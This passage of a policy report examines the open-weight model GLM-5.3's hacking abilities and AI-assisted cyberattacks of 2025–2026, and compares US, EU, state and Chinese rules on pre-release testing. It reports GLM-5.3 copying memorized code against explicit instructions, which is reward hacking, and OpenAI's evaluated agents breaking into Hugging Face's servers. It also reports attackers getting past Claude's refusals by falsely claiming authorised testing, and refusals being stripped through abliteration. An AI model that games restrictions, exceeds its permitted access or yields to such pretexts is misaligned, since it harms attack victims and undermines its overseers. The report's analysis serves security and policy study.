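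A developer who published only the refusal rate would therefore have made GLM-5.3 look about as safe as Claude. But when Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get around the refusals in simulated tests, they succeeded between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with GLM-5.3 and never with safeguarded Claude models.

This comparison favours Anthropic's product, and Anthropic chose the techniques. The result may also reflect the filters and input limits that the provider of a closed model can add. It is good evidence that an attacker would find GLM-5.3 easier to misuse than Claude, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety training would hold up better if Claude's weights were public.

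Anthropic also made abliterated copies. Its researchers had no experience with the method, and the computing cost about $4,400, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish news report. DonanımHaber puts the full model's refusal rate afterwards at 3 per cent. Tom's Hardware puts it at 6 per cent, and the smaller Flash model's at 14 per cent. Kumari reports that the altered model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

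Altering GLM-5.3 took far more computing power than the Financial Times needed to alter Llama 3.3, but the cost is still trivial for a criminal group. Most users would never have to pay it, because other people were already sharing copies with the refusals removed by the end of September, about a month after the weights came out.

The model's size is a bigger practical obstacle. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. At one byte per parameter, its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes, which requires ten graphics processors of a kind that can each hold all of gpt-oss-120b. Few people have such equipment at home, but an attacker could rent it or use a compressed copy of the model. Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions by late October. The smaller Flash model needs less than half as much memory.

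### Answers from memory

Irregular's other tests raised doubts about what some cyber scores measure. Its researchers inserted vulnerabilities into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. They then used an AI agent to help review transcripts of successful runs, and found that the model had often reconstructed the original code from memory. According to Pogorelec, this contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successes they examined.

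Memorization helps because popular open-source code appears many times in models' training data. A model that has memorized the original version of a file can compare it with the altered version, and any difference is a likely place for the planted flaw. This takes much less understanding of security than working out from the code alone why it is dangerous. It also wouldn't work on a company's private software, which isn't in the model's training data.

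In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were false. The figure also comes from the tests with planted flaws, so it doesn't directly cast doubt on the three multistage attacks that GLM-5.3 completed. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem affects more than this comparison.

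Using remembered code broke no rules in those tests. In a separate set, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly copied it word for word to reach the right answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model reaches the expected result by bypassing a restriction the task was meant to impose. Z.ai had tried to prevent reward hacking during training. Graders who look only at the final answer would miss it, and training that rewards such answers could teach the model to ignore instructions more often. Irregular advised organisations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

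The finding is also relevant to Z.ai's own results. CyberGym tests whether models can find known flaws in existing software, so a model may have seen the code, the fix or a public discussion of the flaw during training. To prevent cheating, Z.ai removed the files' version history and limited web access to a few approved sites, but neither measure affects what a model learned in training. Since every leading model scored around 80 per cent or above, familiarity with the code may have raised all their scores and hidden differences in skill.

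Memory explains much less of GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits. ExploitBench gives the model the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is, so most of the remaining work is exploiting it. Remembering accounts of similar exploits could still help. The new flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with the model are harder to attribute to memory, because no description of them had been published.

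## The Hugging Face breach and other incidents: which models attackers and defenders used

Test results like GLM-5.3's show how much a model could help an attacker, but not whether attackers use it. Several of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved closed models instead. However, investigators can identify closed models more easily, so these models are probably overrepresented in the published cases.

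### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing by OpenAI. Hugging Face did not know OpenAI's models were involved when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions, but the company could not tell whether the system used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The commands a victim sees don't necessarily reveal which model produced them.

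OpenAI (2026), which operated the models, acknowledged on 21 July that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and described a more capable unreleased model, but its president told Fortune (2026) that these were only two of the models involved. The identification is about as reliable as such evidence can be, because OpenAI had its own records and little reason to claim an attack it had not caused. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done.

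Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' guardrails blocked. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 attacker actions over four and a half days. The agents had encrypted much of their code, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. Hugging Face estimates that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours. Because the company ran the model itself, the attack data, including stolen credentials, stayed in-house.

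This is a real case of refusals hindering a defender. GLM-5.2 was useful without anyone removing its refusals, which is consistent with CAISI's earlier finding that the model rarely refused security work with no stated malicious purpose. But the case is weaker evidence that open-weight models can prevent attacks, because Hugging Face documented GLM-5.2 reconstructing an intrusion that had already succeeded. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic quoted by The Next Web called this overstated.

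Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. Providers could help by approving security teams in advance, though those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

### Deliberate attacks with closed models

The Hugging Face attackers were agents in a developer's own test, but in other cases people deliberately used closed models against their targets. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it reported in November. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

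Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that the attackers disguised malicious commands as harmless requests and passed the attack off to the model as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Anthropic could identify the model with near certainty because the attackers were using its service. Outsiders have less evidence about who the attackers were. Anthropic had "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but Fox Business noted that no independent agency had confirmed this, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had discovered the campaign and linked it to China.

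In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS reported that, without help from any provider, they had identified the models a hacker was using. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, he had broken into a server owned by a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack others. The friend downloaded the hacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the hacker's AI agents ran on that server, so the researchers recovered his prompts, the tools the agents had used and the models' written reasoning.

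The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies, but not whether the hacker made money from the stolen data. They leave little doubt that he used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, although accounts differ on whether the Claude version was Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The evidence for his identity is also unusually strong for such a case, because he edited his own CV on the compromised server.

The hacker was not very skilled. He often gave vague instructions and left Claude to find weaknesses, write exploits and collect data. According to Uren in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus flagged nine in more than 1,000 sessions. The hacker usually got past refusals by claiming that he had permission to test the targets. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, a request that is harder to explain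 as authorised testing.

Customer checks might not have helped much either. The hacker used a copy of the Claude agent that had belonged to a software developer, and he had archived several other stolen copies. Anthropic's records could therefore have pointed to an innocent customer.

Uren argues that the hacker could easily have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could have run himself. This is plausible, since the attacks were fairly routine, but nobody repeated them with Qwen. Doing so would be a harder test of the model than having it help an expert, because this hacker relied on the model for much of the planning as well as the code.

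Anthropic has published other cases involving its own models. In August 2025, it described a criminal who used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and plan how to extort his victims. In September 2026, it reported attacks on multiple victims by a state espionage operator, several people seeking money, and a hacktivist with stolen access keys (Anthropic, 2026). It also warned that an attack's technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, since AI can supply skills the attacker lacks.

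### Why locally run models leave less evidence

CBS News notes that misuse of locally run models is harder to see because no provider has a record of the requests. The victim may not be able to supply the missing information either, as Hugging Face's initial uncertainty showed.

Investigators can still find logs on the attacker's machine. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers mostly used closed models. But the logs came from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so they can't show what share of all hackers use closed models. An application connected to a local model might leave similar logs, but without a provider's records, investigators depend much more on the attacker making a mistake.

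A rough model shows how much this could distort the published record:

documented attacks = actual attacks × chance that someone identifies the model and publishes the case

A short list of known attacks with open-weight or altered models is poor evidence that few have happened, because investigators may identify and publicly report a smaller share of them than of attacks with closed models. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open-weight or altered models, run locally, in another 100. If investigators identify and report 20 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, the public record will contain 20 attacks with closed models and two with local ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

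It also does not show that there have been many. Attackers may have good reasons to prefer closed models. The best ones are more capable, an attacker with a stolen account doesn't have to buy suitable hardware, and closed models' safeguards did little to stop the hacker in the OALABS case. The thousands of altered models online show that refusals are easy to avoid, but not how often criminals use these models to avoid them.

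### The October disclosures

Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and some security specialists called the month "Black October". The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language reportedly used by about 70 per cent of websites. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* checked whether attackers had used each of the five. The table includes warnings from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

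| Problem | Fix or containment | Evidence of exploitation by about the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts; 24 compromised firewalls reported |
| Brotli, a program for decompressing web data | 21 October | Listed by CISA, but few public details; one recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory replays |
| Plex, home media server software | Early August | Confirmed attacks that installed cryptocurrency miners and other unwanted software |
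| GitLab, a software development platform | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts against an earlier one |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, a company that issued website certificates | 17 October | No confirmed malicious use |

Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a disclosed flaw is not necessarily an attack, and a rise in disclosures does not mean that successful attacks have risen at the same rate. Many disclosures come from defenders who want the flaws repaired. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that the security company Calif found the PHP2Shell flaws using OpenAI's most advanced models, and Google's security company Wiz found them using in-house models.

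In 2024, researchers identified some of the problems behind the flaws but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Calif combined AI with human expertise to build working exploits in early August. So defenders using closed models had found the flaws and shown how to exploit them more than two months before the public announcement.

Details of the exploit leaked before the fix was ready. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions later, but by 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to be adapted to each target, so sending the same one to many servers usually fails. Hacktron found that leading closed models could adapt the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested could not, though it expects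 that gap to narrow.

On 26 October, the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had taken control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Unit 42, another security group, verified the attackers' tools and the reported results. Dream Research found signs that the attackers had used AI to build some of their tools, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hacktron's account does not identify a model either.

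The Plex attacks may have needed little help from AI. They began about a day after a researcher published a description of the flaws. The fix had been available for more than two months by then, but many owners had not updated their software. Even with PHP2Shell, nearly half of the organisations originally affected still had vulnerable machines a week after the fix came out, according to Wiz's data.

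### Did GLM-5.3 cause the harm people predicted?

People had been arguing about such predictions since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of cyber tests. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release could not test what would happen once people could download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. The release of GLM-5.3 came closer to testing this.

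Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such a leak to cause more incidents, but not a sudden jump in risk. He also accused prominent critics of open-weight models of predicting unprecedented damage to critical computer systems, and he expected them to be wrong.

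The October disclosures prompted Lambert to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Some critics, he reported, objected that the AI community had never predicted a true disaster. In response, he quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic's warning that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". He considered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable.

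Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. Both sides now expect serious disruption and differ mainly on how bad it will be.

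On the same day, Epoch AI published evidence that GLM-5.3 could build exploits useful in real attacks. When developers publish a fix, the changed code can reveal the flaw before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay in Firefox. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website.

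GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report. Each exploit also relied on a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Anthropic's much cheaper Chrome exploit started from two known flaws, while Epoch left GLM-5.3 to find suitable ones itself.

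Epoch's results cover finding flaws and building exploits, but not completing an attack. Lambert stresses that an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* also treats finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate steps, but says that building the exploit has historically been the step most limited by a shortage of experts. Making that step easier could therefore increase attacks substantially, even if the other steps remain as difficult as before.

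The evidence from October does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the wave of disclosures or the attacks that followed. The people known to have found the PHP flaws used other models, and nobody has publicly identified the model, if any, behind the firewall attacks. Fasano and colleagues claimed in September that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, which can be true without a visible rise in successful attacks.

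Some of the predicted harms would be hard to trace to a model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worried about attackers finding unknown flaws in private and using fine-tuned open-weight models to run long scams with little human supervision. Damage on the scale of Wiblin's "actual disaster" would be much harder to miss, even if nobody could identify the model. Lambert therefore has a stronger case against the most extreme predictions than against the claim that open-weight models are already helping criminals.

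His conclusion about a leak in April is less well supported. A leak then would have removed defenders' four-month head start, because attackers could have started searching at the same time, while many flaws in critical software were still unrepaired.

A full record of attacks with GLM-5.3 was also unlikely by the end of October 2026, because the model's weights had been public for only about two months. Anthropic took about that long to publish the 2025 espionage case after detecting the activity on its own service.

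## The US order of June 2026, the EU AI Act and state laws: what must be tested

OpenAI and Z.ai each decided for themselves how to test gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 and when to publish the weights. By December 2026 the United States, the European Union, China and several American states had rules that touch on such decisions. Some require a developer to test its model, while others only require it to publish what it found or let an outside auditor check its work. None of the American or European rules described here requires a developer to get official approval before publishing a model's weights.

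### What the American order sets up

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, directs federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

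The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, which is not necessarily right before the public release.

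The agencies had 60 days to finish the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended a meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release.

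That last request would make the results more relevant to the released model, though not to altered copies of it. The order lets the agencies choose the tests. Because the benchmarks are classified, the public cannot tell whether they include anything like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

Outside experts cannot check the threshold either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody independent can catch mistakes. It proposes that the standards be assessed by government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money.

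OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent a few years voluntarily submitting models for testing to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, though the details later disappeared from its website. The order added a formal designation based on cyber skill and gave the NSA the deciding role.

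### Whether the order covers open-weight models

The order does not mention open-weight models. Its definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capability, so the official text would allow the NSA director to designate a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. The exclusion that the press reported comes from the unpublished framework.

Several people briefed on the August meeting told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Two people familiar with the discussions gave Reuters a similar account, published in The Business Times as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The two reports may rely on some of the same people, and nobody outside can check them against the text.

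The exclusion may not last, because *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the same meeting described open-weight models as currently exempt but said they were considering including them. Fortune (2026) found that even companies that publish weights were unsure whether they could voluntarily submit a model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

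The reported definition would leave out a successor to gpt-oss, Meta's Llama models and Nvidia's Nemotron as well as Chinese models, but the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, like most press coverage, focused on China. Including open-weight models would affect American developers more than Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that."

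CAISI can test a model like GLM-5.3 without the framework by downloading the weights once they are public, as it did with GLM-5.2. By then, the result can no longer affect the release.

### Whether Washington can stop a release

The order's provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. A developer can therefore decline the review, or take part and release the model regardless of what the government finds.

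In practice, the government may have more influence than this suggests, at least over closed models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In August, five Democratic senators complained about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and asked for legislation instead.

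A suspension like Anthropic's works because the developer still runs the model. For an open-weight model, the same kind of pressure would have to come before the developer publishes the weights, and it would work much better on an American company than on one in Beijing.

In September the White House added another voluntary commitment, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI but not Z.ai. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits them to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, audits and outside evaluations. The controls cover cybersecurity and include preventing models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. These audits can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but they give the government no power to refuse a release.

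The order applies indirectly to people who misuse altered models. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, whatever model they used. Prosecution comes only after an attack, and investigators must first find the attacker.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had not made testing compulsory by the start of December. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans.

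The NSA would have 30 days for its evaluation and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, so the bill, unlike the June order, would come close to requiring approval. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could proceed with the release.

The bill would also require a review before deploying a model that has undergone "substantial modifications". That might cover someone who retrains an open-weight model, depending on how regulators define a covered model and a substantial modification. Removing refusals barely changes what a model knows, so a definition based only on capability could exclude that change.

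Gottheimer also has a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This might protect the government from flaws in the models, but it would not restrict anyone else's use of GLM-5.3.

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill on CAISI before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January. The bill would establish CAISI in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override state AI laws only where they are less strict.

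### The EU AI Act's testing duty

The EU AI Act requires some testing. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, including those based in the United States or China. Under the European Commission's guidelines, publishing a model on a download site counts as placing it on the EU market.

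The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's introduction, this evaluation should take place before the model first goes on the market, and the risks to consider include offensive cyber capabilities.

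It also lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. This suggests that the provider of an open-weight model should consider what happens after someone alters it, although Article 55 does not explicitly require a test of a retrained or abliterated copy. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, testers should match the efforts realistic attackers would make to draw out a model's capabilities. For an open-weight model, those efforts would plausibly include fine-tuning.

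### The limits of the open-source exemption

Under the EU AI Act, providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to companies that build on their models. They still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must do adversarial testing even if they publish the weights.

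The exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. gpt-oss qualifies under its Apache 2.0 licence. Kimi K3 probably does not, because some businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to it, and the Commission's guidelines treat such conditions as incompatible with the exemption.

Whether a model has to undergo adversarial testing therefore depends mainly on its training compute. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b gives 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format. Even at full speed, that gives

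2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = about 7.6 × 10^24 operations

Real training runs use well under half of a processor's full speed, so gpt-oss-120b was probably far below the threshold, unless OpenAI used a lot of extra computing to generate training data, which can also count toward it. OpenAI's worst-case test therefore probably went beyond what the Act required.

GLM-5.3 is harder to place. Z.ai trained GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same size, on 28.5 trillion tokens, with about 40 billion parameters active at a time. A standard rule of thumb gives

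6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = about 6.8 × 10^24 operations

If GLM-5.3 started from a similar base, that stage alone would leave it below the threshold. The reinforcement learning that made it better at hacking also counts, and could have pushed the model over the threshold. A compute threshold doesn't suit a model like this well, because Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score without training a new base model.

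### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to it for that purpose. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

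A provider can put a model on the market without the Commission's prior approval. The Commission could still use these powers to prevent some harm by making a company fix or withdraw a closed model quickly. With an open-weight model, a withdrawal order would stop the provider from offering the files, but copies already downloaded would still work.

gpt-oss came out three days after the rules took effect, so OpenAI had to meet whatever duties applied from the start. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. They include Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the systemic-risk threshold.

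### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a model can become the provider of the result, with duties limited to the change. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that this happens when the modification significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, they use

compute used for the modification > one-third of the compute used to train the original

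For gpt-oss-120b, one-third is about 700,000 processor hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, a much larger model.

By this indicator, people who publish abliterated models almost never become providers, so these rules do not require them to test the models. The original provider remains responsible for the model it released but does not have to test every altered copy. The guidelines are not binding and their one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk even though it takes little computing.

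The test is probably most useful against companies that retrain models on a large scale, because they are easier to identify and can afford to comply. But small changes can matter more for misuse. More than 1,000 people have published altered models on Hugging Face, and it would be difficult to apply all provider duties to each of them even if the law allowed it.

### California, New York and Illinois

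American states have been more active on AI than Congress. Lawmakers had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 states by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most concern subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, and only a few deal with the most powerful models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a covered model or a substantially modified version, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

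The law applies to published weights as well as hosted services, but it does not require a particular red-teaming exercise or an outside audit, or let the state block a release. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk under the law only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition may not cover a skilled attacker who uses a model for parts of an operation, the case that Wallace and colleagues worried about most.

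Someone who abliterates a covered model does not become a developer under SB 53, because developer status depends on how much computing power the person used for training. Training gpt-oss-120b took far less computing power than the threshold, and training GLM-5.3 probably did too.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

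The Illinois rules that Slaughter and May list cover employers' use of AI in employment and recruitment. They don't require developers to test a model's hacking skills.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and let the attorney general sue to enforce it.

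SB 1047 dealt with altered copies more directly than any of the laws described above. Its definition of "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies with limited fine-tuning and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. It would also have had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, which would have come close to requiring a worst-case test. Anyone whose fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million would have become responsible for a new covered model.

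The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but only the models and derivatives under their control, since they cannot switch off other copies. They could therefore still have published weights if they had managed the risk sufficiently beforehand.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous. The cases here partly support him. The model gpt-oss would not have reached the bill's threshold, and GLM-5.3 probably would not have either, even though it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

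### What Chinese rules test for

China requires security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and registers them before they open to the public. The rules took effect in 2023 and apply to services offered to people in mainland China, but they do not clearly apply to a company that only posts model weights for download abroad.

A 2024 technical document, the basis for a later national standard, sets out how to test the services. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields. Testers draw on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and may refuse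 no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.

The Next Web reports that Graham Webster of Stanford University makes the same point about Chinese rules in general, saying they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A model can pass the 2024 tests without anyone measuring whether it can build an exploit. The tests also examine the service people use, so they give little information about a downloaded copy that no longer refuses requests.

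In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. The ban could affect open-weight releases much more than the existing tests do, because it could stop a company from publishing weights abroad, and the tests do not. Its effect would depend on how officials decide which models it covers.

### How the rules apply to three models

The table shows how each rule, as it stood at the start of December 2026, would apply to each model if the model were new. The altered copy is a version of gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 that an anonymous person has abliterated and posted online.

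| Rule | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-5.3 | Anonymous altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | No duty to test; reportedly excluded from the voluntary review | The same, but CAISI can test the published weights | No duty to test; criminal law applies to anyone who uses it in an attack |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA review before release, if regulators define it as covered | The same on paper, but hard to enforce against a company in Beijing | Review only if the change counts as substantial and officials can find whoever made it |
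| EU AI Act | Copyright and training-data duties; adversarial testing only if the Commission designates it | Adversarial testing if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations or the Commission designates it | Probably no duty, because abliteration uses far less than a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | Below the threshold | Probably below the threshold | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | No duty |
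| Illinois' employment rules | No duty to test hacking skills | No duty to test hacking skills | No duty to test hacking skills |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below the threshold | Probably below the threshold | Not covered unless the original was |
| Chinese service rules | Only if someone offers it to the public in mainland China | Content tests for Z.ai's public service in China, but not clearly for the weights | Only if someone offers it to the public in mainland China |

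## What mandatory pre-release testing could and could not prevent

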